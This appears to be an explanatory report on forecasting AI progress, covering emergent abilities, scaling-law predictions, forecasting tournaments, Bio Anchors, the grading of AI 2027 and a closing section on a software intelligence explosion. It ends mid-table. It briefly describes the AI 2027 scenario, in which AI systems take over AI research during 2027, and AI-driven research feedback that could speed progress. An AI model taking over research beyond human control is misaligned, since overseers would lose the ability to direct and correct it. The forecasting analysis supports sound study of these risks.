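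Neither experiment properly tests a patchwork, which depends on agents with different strengths. Avalon-M1's specialists were all the same model with different instructions. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on BrowseComp-Plus. Those with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model, while those that debated scored 2 points higher. But most of these mixed teams combined strong and weak models from the same company. A better test would combine models that are each best at something, then compare the group with the best single agent, given all the group's tools and as many tokens.

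Zarov and colleagues report that OpenAI had around 10,000 agents running at once in the group that produced its claimed proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Kim and colleagues tested teams of up to nine agents, and Qian and colleagues' largest network was about a fifth the size of OpenAI's group. We can't use their equations to work out whether 1,000 agents would have been enough, or whether one agent could have found the proof with the same number of tokens and much more time.

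## Can a coming jump be read from earlier models?

The equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to teams of agents could not predict much about a new arrangement until someone had tried it. Measuring today's weaker models might give an earlier warning of a new ability, if the ability grows gradually before anyone notices it.

### Abilities that seem to appear from nowhere

Small models' scores sometimes show no sign of a coming jump. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extending the small models' results. On a set of short arithmetic problems, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, then did far better than chance. Google's LaMDA models stayed near zero until about 10²³ operations.

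Some techniques also helped only above a certain scale. Chain-of-thought prompting beat ordinary prompting on maths problems only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. Fine-tuning on written instructions also helped at that scale, but it worsened the performance of models trained with 7 × 10²¹ operations or fewer. A developer who tried either technique on a small model would probably have abandoned it. The thresholds weren't fixed, though, and another team soon got fine-tuning on instructions to work in smaller models with a different design.

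GPT-3 also did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design was the cause and suggested a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design as GPT-3 and about eight times the compute. Even GPT-3's developers could not tell whether the model needed a different design or more scale.

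Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and a single mistake spoils the result. If mistakes are independent, the chance of success is the accuracy per step raised to the 20th power:

| Accuracy per step | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% |
| 85% | 3.9% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |

Accuracy per step rises by the same amount each time, but success on the whole task barely changes at first and then rises sharply. Someone who scored the individual steps could have extended the trend in the first three rows to predict the fourth.

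This explains some jumps but not others. Wei and colleagues had considered this explanation and pointed out that abilities also emerged on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) replaced accuracy on two multiple-choice exams with the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Scores still turned sharply upwards once the model's pre-training loss fell below a certain level.

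Random variation between training runs can also hide a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small models that differed only in the random numbers used in training. On addition problems longer than those in the training data, their results fell into distinct clusters, even on a continuous measure of error. The average over many models could therefore rise smoothly even if each model either learned the skill or didn't.

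The argument that sudden jumps come from how tasks are scored therefore helps a forecaster who can find a quantity that improves smoothly and knows how it relates to the final score. Wei and colleagues checked six emergent tasks and found that the loss on the correct answers improved in small models, but they couldn't use this to predict when the scores would jump.

### Predicting what a known technique will add

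Training compute is a poor measure of a model's strength when some developers use it more efficiently than others. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) instead used the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on eight ordinary tests of knowledge, common sense, maths, programming and similar skills. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, so a few combined scores can summarise all eight. The first, roughly an overall average, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation between models, and the first three together accounted for about 97 percent.

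The method then has two parts:

capability = θ × log(training compute) + ν

success rate = σ(β × capability + α)

Here σ is the logistic curve. The constants θ and ν differ between model families, while α and β depend only on the task. With three capabilities, β has three values. A forecaster can skip the first equation and predict performance on a hard task from scores on easier ones, even if the developer keeps the model's training compute secret.

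Ruan and colleagues predicted the gain from chain-of-thought prompting by fitting one curve to scores on school maths problems without the technique and another to scores with it. The distance between the curves is the predicted gain. They fitted the curves to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² operations, then checked them against 30 stronger models. The predictions were fairly accurate, and more reliable than predictions from training compute or model size. Ruan and colleagues also showed that chain of thought helps more as models get stronger, which a single compute-equivalent gain can't represent.

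Ruan and colleagues published their curves in May 2024 and checked them in September against 20 newly collected models, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The curves predicted the new models' results well on four supposedly emergent tasks. In a separate test on six other benchmarks, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) found that a single combined score predicted results with a typical error of 6.8 points, compared with 10.2 points for predictions from training compute.

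But the method needs results from weaker models that already use the technique being forecast. Ruan and colleagues studied simple prompting and left fine-tuning and heavier use of inference compute to later work. Their curves could predict that asking a stronger model to reason would help more, but not what would happen when OpenAI trained o1 to reason at much greater length, four months after their paper came out.

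### When every model scores zero

A curve needs some scores above chance, so it fails for a task that no existing model can do. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get a signal from weaker models. When they fine-tuned models on examples of a task, the ability appeared at an earlier stage of pre-training, and more examples brought it forward further. They described this with two equations:

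score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

E = k × (log D)^α + C

L is the model's pre-training loss, B is roughly the score from guessing, and E is the loss at which the ability appears. D is the number of fine-tuning examples, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Reducing D to the few examples in an ordinary prompt gives the loss at which the ability should appear without fine-tuning.

The researchers fitted the equations to partly trained copies of a model with 3 billion parameters, then tested them on models with 7 and 13 billion. On all four benchmarks, the predicted loss was within 0.1 nats (the unit of loss) of the actual loss. But 0.1 nats can correspond to a large difference in model size. For another family of models, Snell and colleagues equate 0.15 nats with going from 70 billion parameters to 325 billion, so 0.1 nats in that family would correspond to nearly a threefold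 difference in size.

They could also predict only a short way ahead. The longest lead was on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, where models trained with less than a quarter of the compute needed for the jump were enough to predict it. The jump took 3.9 times the compute of the models used to predict it on school maths, 2.3 times on judging grammar and 1.9 times on common-sense questions. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, these leads give between six months and a year of warning.

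One test of the method involved a gain that didn't come from compute. It compared two versions of the same model family that differed only in their training text, and the method correctly predicted that the version trained on newer text would reach the MMLU threshold first. A developer could use the method to compare datasets before paying for a large training run.

Snell and colleagues also made a prediction about APPS, a set of hard programming problems. Meta's LLaMA 2 models solved almost none of them, and the researchers predicted that the ability would appear at about 325 billion parameters, with a 90 percent interval from 250 to 500 billion. Meta never released a LLaMA 2 model that large, so nobody can check the prediction.

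A newer method reaches much further. Instead of fine-tuning a weak model, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, give it part of the answer. In the booking website example, they might show the model the first half of a worked solution, or the whole solution with random words hidden. Models that fail completely on their own then begin to score, and their scores rise smoothly with the amount of help. Apart from a minimum score for the weakest models, the equation is

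score = L + (A − L) × σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

where C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, and L and A are the lower and upper limits of the curve. Setting H to zero predicts how a larger model will do without help.

On school maths, models trained with at most 10²⁰ operations scored near zero unaided. When a stronger model influenced their choice of each word, their scores predicted the score of a model trained with a thousand times more compute to within 3 points of its actual 25.9 percent. An ordinary curve fitted to the same small models gave a prediction 13 points too low. Across three benchmarks and several model families, using hints that revealed parts of a solution instead cut the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3.

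This is the best evidence so far that people can predict an apparent jump from models that show no sign of it. But the small and large models in each family used much the same training recipe. The method predicts the effect of scaling up that recipe, so a better recipe could make the forecast far too low.

The effects of post-training are harder to predict because it changes how the model is trained. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) tests which pre-trained models would make good coding agents, using records of successful work by agents that have already been post-trained. Its rankings of ten models closely matched their scores after post-training. The test can help a developer choose which model to post-train, but it requires an existing agent that can already do the work.

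### A forecast for January 2026

None of these methods gives a date. Pimpale and colleagues added one in February 2025 by working in two steps:

Elo = c × release date + d

benchmark score = σ(e × Elo + f)

Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and choose the better one. The first step extends the trend in the ratings of the best models. The second step uses results from all available models to estimate how a model with a given rating would score on a particular benchmark.

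They tried six versions of this approach on past data from 38 models and six benchmarks. In each of three rounds, they fitted the equations to older models and predicted the next group. These were the typical errors for the best models, in percentage points:

| Route to the benchmark score | From release date | From training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Through Elo | 9.5 | 19.7 |
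| Through a combined benchmark score | 8.2 | 10.5 |

The two most accurate forecasting methods used no compute figures, but this doesn't show that progress is independent of compute. Developers used more compute every year, and the date trend includes that growth. If compute stopped growing, a forecast based on dates would probably be too high. The backtest also provides limited evidence, because few models were the best of their time and some test periods lasted only two months.

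The real forecast went through Elo ratings because they were available for nearly all the leading models. Seventeen models ran in a simple scaffold with a command line, Python and a file editor, with a limit of 50 messages per task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 33 percent of the bugs in SWE-bench Verified with this scaffold, compared with 62 percent for the best public scaffold known to use the same model.

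Pimpale and colleagues therefore made two forecasts for January 2026. The low-elicitation forecast used only results from their own scaffold, and the high-elicitation forecast added the best published results:

| Benchmark | Low elicitation | High elicitation |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 55% | 66% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; experts score 1) | 0.73 | No forecast |

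With high elicitation, the forecast date for a score of 90 percent on SWE-bench Verified was around March 2026, with a 95 percent interval from October 2025 to September 2027. With low elicitation, it was January 2028.

The forecasts can be checked against Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Anthropic reported a score of about 81 percent with its own setup, and the benchmark's public leaderboard listed about 74 percent for the same model in the bare mini-SWE-agent scaffold. The high forecast was about 6 points too high, and the low one was about 20 points too low.

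The low forecast's error can also be measured in time. Its curve goes from 54 percent to 90 percent in two years, and on a logistic curve the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), rise at a constant rate:

yearly rise = (2.20 − 0.16) / 2 = 1.02

time from 54% to 74% = (1.05 − 0.16) / 1.02 ≈ 0.87 years

Models using mini-SWE-agent, a simple scaffold, were more than ten months ahead of the forecast, though the comparison is inexact because the forecast was based on a different scaffold.

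The forecasts were most wrong about the gap between the two kinds of scaffold. The gap was 29 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Pimpale and colleagues forecast that it would be 33 points in January 2026, but it was about 7 for Opus 4.5. One likely reason is that later models had learned in training to do much of what good scaffolds did. Guo, Hao and colleagues also describe this trend in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026).

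Longer reasoning probably contributed too. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that models like o1 might progress faster than either forecast, since almost all their data came from models without reasoning training. Progress did outpace the forecast for the simple scaffold, but not the forecast for the best scaffolds. The average of the two forecasts, 70.5 percent, was closer to the simple scaffold's result than the forecast made for that scaffold.

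SWE-bench Verified also has flaws that affect both comparisons. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of its 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4 percent of these, about 82 problems, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 84 percent, so reaching the predicted 87 would have meant passing at least 17 problems with faulty tests. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training, which could have raised their scores. The 6-point shortfall is therefore weak evidence that progress was slower than forecast. The much smaller gap between scaffolds is harder to explain this way, because both results come from the same model and problems.

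### Reasoning from the difficulty of the task

Forecasters can learn little from score trends about a task that no model can yet do. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that they should instead ask how hard the task is and what resources a machine would need to learn it. Erdil accepts that trends are often the better guide to how fast AI will improve at things it can already do to some extent.

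His main evidence is that earlier forecasters did badly when they assumed future AI would be a better version of the current kind. A 2016 article by the AI researcher Andrew Ng included a table of what AI could do at the time. It didn't mention answering questions, generating images, programming or mathematics, all of which became central within a decade. Someone who extended the trends in that table would have missed the most important changes.

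Erdil instead starts from the human brain, which shows what resources are enough for human-level intelligence. By his estimates, it performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or 10²⁴ over the first 30 years of life. Its learning algorithm must be much smaller than 100 megabytes, because the genome has to hold the instructions for building a brain. AI developers already have enough compute, and enough data for most tasks, so what they lack is an algorithm as good as the brain's.

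He then estimates the chance of finding one. Evolution can't have used more than about 10⁴⁵ operations to produce the brain, and AI developers have probably spent between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ so far. Erdil assumes that the amount needed is equally likely to fall in any factor of ten between those figures and 10⁴⁵, and that the total spent will grow a thousandfold by 2030. A thousandfold is three factors of ten, so the chance of success is

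3 / (45 − 30) = 20 percent

or about 16 percent if developers have spent only 10²⁶. He halves the 20 percent to allow for errors in the model, which gives a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2030. He thinks the true chance is significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more compute.

The 20 percent estimate depends heavily on his assumptions. It would rise to 30 percent if 10⁴⁰ operations, rather than the physical upper limit of 10⁴⁵, were certain to be enough. Nobody knows whether the chances are spread evenly. The calculation also uses growth in compute to determine when the discovery happens, so it isn't a forecast apart from compute.

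Erdil's predictions about which tasks AI will do well first are easier to test. He expects AI to do well where it has plenty of data and where evolution hasn't given humans a highly efficient algorithm. By this reasoning, AI should get good at scientific reasoning before movement and perception, although many people think science is harder. AI's progress in maths since then fits this order, but someone who extended the trend from o1 would have predicted that progress too.

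The results with hints weaken part of his case, because they show that extrapolating from models that score zero is sometimes possible. But the method requires worked solutions and a stable training recipe. Nobody could have used it in 2016 to predict which new training methods would let AI write programs.

### Techniques that nobody has invented

Fine-tuning and hints come closest to estimating the gain from a technique that doesn't exist yet, because they show how much a model would improve if something supplied what it lacks. For example, if a model fixes most bugs once it has seen a plan for each solution, a training method that taught it to plan equally well could produce a large gain. A tester can measure that potential gain today without knowing how the method would work. The result can't be used to predict whether or when anyone will find such a method, and a new technique might help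 in a way that no hint imitates.

Trends based on release dates cover future inventions, but only as an average. The ratings of leading models rose partly because researchers kept finding better methods, so extending the line assumes that new methods will keep arriving at about the same rate and with about the same effect. The line also spreads their combined effect evenly over time, which removes the jumps. A forecaster could widen the interval around the line to allow for jumps, but would need to know how often past changes of method had produced errors as large as the ten-month error on SWE-bench Verified.

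## How have forecasters done when methods changed?

In August 2021 the best published language model could solve about 7 percent of MATH, a benchmark of 12,000 middle and high school maths problems. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher whose group had released the benchmark, then paid professional forecasters to predict the best scores on MATH and three other benchmarks for each June from 2022 to 2025. For June 2022 they predicted 12.7 percent on MATH. The best score turned out to be 50.3 percent, by Google's Minerva model, according to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022). The forecasters hadn't expected a score above 50 percent until 2025.

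### How Minerva got to 50 percent

Google built Minerva from its PaLM models. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022), in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, describe two changes. They trained PaLM further on scientific papers and on web pages with mathematics in them, cleaning the pages in a way that kept the formulas intact. They also had the model write many solutions to each problem and took the most common final answer, which meant 64 solutions for the largest model and 256 for the smaller ones. These are the scores on MATH at each step:

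| Parameters | PaLM | After technical text | With majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

The largest PaLM scored about 4 points below the forecast. Further training on technical text added 24.8 points, and the vote added another 16.7. The extra training covered 26 billion tokens, compared with the 780 billion PaLM had already seen, so it added only about 3 percent to training compute. The vote took 64 times as much inference compute. Even without the vote, Minerva beat the forecast by 21 points, so more than half of the 38-point surprise came from better training text and needed almost no extra training or inference compute.

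Model size still mattered, because it made the new methods worth more. Going from 8 to 540 billion parameters added 7 points to plain PaLM but 25 to the version with both changes. The split between compute and method therefore depends on which one we add first:

bigger model first: 7.3 points from size, then 41.5 from method

new methods first: 23.9 points from method, then 24.9 from size

So model size accounts for between 15 and 51 percent of the rise from 1.5 to 50.3. But even the smallest Minerva beat the forecast, scoring 14.1 percent without any voting. By the usual formula of six operations per parameter per token, it took about 4.9 × 10²² operations to train, less than a sixth of what GPT-3 had taken by 2020.

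The main ingredient, training a model on specialised text, was already known in 2021. OpenAI had trained Codex on computer code that year, and Lewkowycz and colleagues present their work as applying the same approach to mathematics. Other papers from 2021 had drawn many answers from a model and filtered them, although the paper Lewkowycz and colleagues cite for majority voting came out in 2022. The size of the gain was much harder to guess. The obvious small experiment, fine-tuning on MATH's own practice problems, raised the smallest PaLM's score only from 1.5 to 5.6 percent. A forecaster who had tried it would probably have felt comfortable with a forecast of 12.7 percent.

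A commenter on Steinhardt's post suggested estimating the size of a gain, without knowing the method behind it, from how quickly scores rise after researchers publish a new benchmark. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the best score rose from 7.3 percent to 49 percent within a year, almost exactly as it did on MATH. A single example picked afterwards can't show that 50 percent was likely, but a forecaster who had collected twenty such cases would surely have given a wider interval.

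### Was it a bad forecast or bad luck?

Google published Minerva's result on the day the forecasts came due. Lewkowycz and colleagues put the best previously published score at 6.9 percent. If the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecasters would have been about 6 points too optimistic, and nobody would cite them for missing a breakthrough.

Published scores were a poor guide to what existing models could do, though. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested davinci-002, the latest model OpenAI had made public, which scored 19.1 percent. So a publicly available model had probably passed the forecast before anyone published its score.

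The contest's software also contributed to the errors. Hypermind, the platform that ran it, limited how wide a forecast could be on some questions. Eli Lifland, who later worked on the estimate of a tenfold yearly gain from tools and scaffolds, reached this limit as a contestant on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, where the forecast was 57.1 percent and the result 68. He doubts that the limit explains his miss on MATH, where the result was 50.3 percent. He thinks it 90 percent likely that this result would have been above his 95th percentile even if he could have chosen any distribution. Steinhardt had also paid the forecasting group Samotsvety about $2,500 for a separate forecast with no such limit, and 50.3 percent was around their 75th percentile for 2026, four years after the actual result.

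Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. On the contest's test of robustness, in which someone alters images slightly to fool a classifier, progress was somewhat slower than they predicted. Steinhardt had found their MATH forecasts surprisingly aggressive, and he suspects that most machine learning researchers would have done worse. As a result, he entered his own forecasts in the next round, as he describes in *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023).

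### The tournament of 2022

A much larger exercise began just as Minerva came out. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts in fields such as AI and nuclear weapons, and others were superforecasters, people with unusually good records on earlier forecasting questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. On four AI questions, participants gave these probabilities to what actually happened:

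| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Experts were less surprised on every question, although the two groups were about equally accurate across the whole tournament. Most participants could have read about Minerva before they finished forecasting, so that jump can't have caused much of the miss on MATH. They underestimated the progress that came after it.

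General caution about technology doesn't explain it either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that forecasters made the opposite error on climate technology, expecting too much progress. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be far cheaper than it was.

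Individual participants couldn't beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. But many of the 38 questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen, which suited those rules. The result is little evidence of whether a trend line would have predicted the Olympiad gold medal, because no AI had come close to one in 2022 and there was hardly a trend to extend.

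The institute has since set up a standing panel of experts, and its 2026 findings include another underestimate. The median forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming-contest problems, was 14 percent, and a model reached 33 percent. However, the benchmark's developers keep adding problems, so the forecast and the result may refer to different sets, and some of the 19-point gap could come from a change in difficulty.

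### Forecasts made after the method was known

Forecasters did better in a survey about 2025, which was open in December 2024. By then OpenAI had released o1, and during the survey period it announced scores for the stronger o3. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the median forecasts with the results:

| Benchmark | Score before o3 | Forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
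|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the five forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. On RE-Bench they were much closer than Pimpale and colleagues' forecast of 0.73 for a simple scaffold. That forecast relied mostly on models without reasoning training.

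In the FrontierMath row, a trend through scores of 2 percent or less could hardly have produced 40 percent. But o3 had already raised the score to 24 percent, so anyone who answered after its announcement had seen over half of the rise. The survey is decent evidence that people can predict how far a new method will go in its first year once they have seen it work, although a year is short and the survey covered only five benchmarks. We can't tell from it whether the same people would have predicted o1.

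### Bio Anchors and the rate of algorithmic progress

Other forecasters model AI progress from its inputs, which at least lets us check each input separately. The best-known example is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 Biological Anchors report. Cotra estimated how many operations training an AGI would take, using comparisons such as the computation a human brain performs. She then estimated how fast effective compute would grow and worked out when it would reach that number. Her central estimate was in the 2050s, which many people now consider much too late.

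Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, went looking for the mistake in 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* he finds that Cotra came close on spending and on the price of computing. He blames the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra had assumed that better methods would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, and Epoch AI's figure is 200 percent, or a factor of 3. With this and some smaller errors, her model had effective compute growing 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold:

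Cotra: 1.3 (methods) × 2.8 (physical compute) ≈ 3.6

Epoch AI: 3.0 (methods) × 3.6 (physical compute) ≈ 10.7

The 2.8 isn't in Alexander's essay but follows from his other numbers. On a logarithmic scale, methods account for about three-quarters of the gap. Compounded over five years, a gap of this size would make the forecast too low by a factor of more than 200. *Takeoff Speeds Update* makes a similar comparison for Tom Davidson's later version of the model and finds a bigger gap, about 12-fold growth a year against 2.5-fold.

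Cotra had taken her rate mainly from one study of image classifiers, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet had fallen 44-fold in seven years. That is a halving about every 16 months, or an improvement of 68 percent a year. She lowered the rate to 30 percent a year, a halving about every 32 months, because she thought researchers would find it easier to improve on a narrow benchmark than on the abilities that matter. Later research suggested that progress is much faster on hard tasks, where people haven't yet found the easy improvements. Cotra had warned that she had spent less time on this number than on any other major part of the model.

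When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's version, its date for AGI moved to 2030. Alexander takes this as a sign that the approach was sound apart from one bad input. But nobody has built AGI yet, so he can compare 2030 only with what people currently expect. So far, we can check only the growth rates.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* disputes even this partial defence. It argues that the hard part was always estimating how many operations AGI would need, and that Cotra had no sound way to do so. It adds that GPT-5 probably used no more than about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation had used about a hundred times more than the last. Longer reasoning at inference made up much of the difference, and a model based on training compute leaves out new methods of this kind. A commenter replies that this gave roughly two years of progress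 but can't continue for long, because the extra inference soon costs more than hiring a person. Alexander also noticed the change, but he thinks it was too small to matter in a model that spans twelve orders of magnitude.

A less comfortable explanation came up in the comments at Astral Codex Ten. If a date in the 2030s would have sounded absurd in 2020, Cotra might have adjusted some other number until the forecast looked respectable. When she shortened her forecast two years later, she changed about five things in the model, and none of them was simply a faster rate of algorithmic progress. Alexander replies that the image study was the only one of its kind she could have used, and that even a generous reading of it would have given a date far too late. This explains the low rate of algorithmic progress fairly well, but it doesn't rule out that she could have adjusted other numbers, as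 her own update shows.

The factor of 3 is itself questionable, since much of it may reflect the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction helping more as training runs grew. Without those two, Byrnes estimates about 30 percent a year, the same as Cotra's number, though he doesn't count better data, so the two estimates aren't quite comparable. Still, Cotra may have been less wrong about how quickly new ideas arrive than about how much existing ideas gain from larger training runs.

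### AI 2027 was too fast

Lifland erred in the other direction in 2025, predicting faster progress than occurred. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measured progress during 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the pace the scenario had predicted. Its authors later revised the figure upward.

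The grade depends a good deal on how the authors average the results. The 65 percent figure gives each category of prediction equal weight. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean is 75 percent and the median is 84 percent, but seven of them were about compute, which the authors consider a weaker guide to their forecast. One low grade also came partly from overestimating how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025, as AI Futures Project explains in a reply to a reader. That made it look as if the speedup had not grown by the end of the year.

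Even the grade for the time-horizon forecast depends on which version of the forecast is used. METR's 80 percent time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the forecasters' model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they published, which contained an error. A reader who relied on the published graph would think they had greatly overestimated the growth, although their model was about right.

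AI 2027's clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025. It rose to 74.5 percent, so the gain was less than a fifth of the one predicted. Faulty problems in the benchmark may have put 85 percent slightly out of reach, but they can't explain a shortfall of more than 10 points.

Compute, which grew mostly as the authors had predicted, doesn't explain the miss well either. The possible exception is the largest single training run, which they think didn't get much bigger after GPT-4.5. The miss therefore seems to reflect what developers got from their compute more than how much they had. OpenAI's annual revenue, however, reached about $20 billion, against a prediction of $18 billion, so slow progress on benchmarks didn't mean that customers were unimpressed.

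Cotra's forecasts for 2025 missed in much the same way, somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on revenue. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that her January 2026 forecast of METR's time horizon for the year already looked too low by early March. The AI Futures team's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also reports slightly shorter timelines, along with a model that uses more kinds of evidence. None of these forecasters has a consistent bias that we could simply correct for.

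### When can we blame the method?

A forecast can be far too low for reasons other than a new method. Companies may have spent more than expected, the benchmark may have been easier than it looked, or the forecasters may have been reluctant to say something that sounded extreme. A method that surprises most forecasters can still be foreseeable. Aschenbrenner, for example, described reasoning training three months before o1.

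The Olympiad gold medal shows how hard it can be to separate the causes of a forecasting error. Between 2022 and 2025, developers greatly increased training compute, trained models to reason and let them reason for much longer. Superforecasters gave the result a 2.3 percent chance, but the tournament had no questions about what they expected from each of those changes. The same probability could come from expecting spending to grow slowly or from doubting that bigger models could write proofs.

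Minerva is a much better case because Lewkowycz and colleagues published the score before and after each change, at three model sizes. They also checked whether the model had memorised the answers. They took the 100 problems that the middle-sized model had solved with the most agreement between samples, searched for them in the mathematical web pages in its training text, and found none. When they reworded twenty problems or changed the numbers, the model did about as well as before. Better training text and voting clearly caused most of the forecasting error, though we can't say exactly how much they would have added to a smaller model that nobody trained.

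Bio Anchors and *AI 2027* separate the causes differently, because they forecast compute as well as the final outcome. Cotra was nearly right about spending, so an investment boom can't explain the whole error. *AI 2027* was mostly right about compute but too optimistic about SWE-bench Verified, so a general shortage of chips doesn't explain the error. But neither case identifies a particular method, because the error that remains after accounting for compute could come from a new idea, better data or a flaw in the test.

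Steinhardt's contest nearly allowed the same check. It included two questions about how much compute different countries and organisations would use, but these were separate from the benchmark questions. If he had also asked for the best MATH score achievable with GPT-3's training compute, we could have compared the forecasts with the smallest Minerva model's score in June 2022, and we would know how much improvement the forecasters had expected from better methods.

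## Could AI-run research cause a jump without more compute?

The scenario in *AI 2027* depended on AI systems taking over AI research. Such systems could find better algorithms, which would make the systems better researchers, and progress might keep speeding up even without new chips. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth set out the case for this feedback, known as a software intelligence explosion, in a 2025 paper for Forethought. According to METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, this feedback compresses many years of progress into months in some economic models.

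A forecast of whether AI-run research could cause a jump without more compute depends on how quickly research effort makes software more efficient, and on how much research AI systems can do without extra chips for their experiments. Forecasters don't need to identify the next breakthrough like the Transformer in advance.

### When does the feedback speed up?

Davidson and Eth's argument turns on a number called r, which is how many times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort to date doubles. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that doubling the software's efficiency also doubles the amount of research they do per day. To double efficiency again, total effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one, but the workforce is twice as productive:

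time for next doubling / time for last doubling = 2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If the first doubling takes 100 days, the next four take this long:

| r | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 119 days | 141 | 168 | 200 |
| 1 | 100 days | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1.2 | 89 days | 79 | 71 | 63 |
| 2 | 71 days | 50 | 35 | 25 |

Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. Above 1, the doublings come faster and faster until software nears some limit or the researchers run short of something else.

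Even then, the acceleration may start gradually. With r at 1.2, the first five doublings take 402 days instead of 500, so a forecaster who expected a steady pace would be off by only about three months. A sudden jump is more likely when research is first automated. If AI multiplied research effort by ten within a few weeks, and effort was all that mattered, the first doubling would take about 10 days instead of 100. Whether the faster pace lasts would then depend on r.

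Published estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Researchers at Epoch AI put it at about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish and about 1.4 for image recognition. In a second 2025 paper for Forethought, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 for AI software, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They gave a 60 percent chance that the feedback would produce more than three years of progress in less than one year, and a 20 percent chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

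Estimates of r from past data may be too high for a case where the number of chips is fixed, because some methods became more effective as training runs grew. Forethought's figures for 2017 to 2025 imply about 14 doublings of efficiency as compute grew, but only about 7 at a fixed small budget. The same research effort produced half as many doublings, which would reduce an r of 1.4 to 0.7. This halving is only a rough guide, but it is large enough to change the answer.

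### A million researchers and no more chips

The main objection is that AI researchers learn by training models, which requires chips. If a company used AI to add the labour of a million researchers but got no more chips, most of those researchers might spend their time waiting to train models.

How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. A standard formula for research output, with labour L and experiment compute K weighted equally, is

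output = [0.5 × L^ρ + 0.5 × K^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ

Starting from L = K = 1 and holding compute fixed, extra labour raises output by these factors:

| σ | Ten times the labour | A hundred times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
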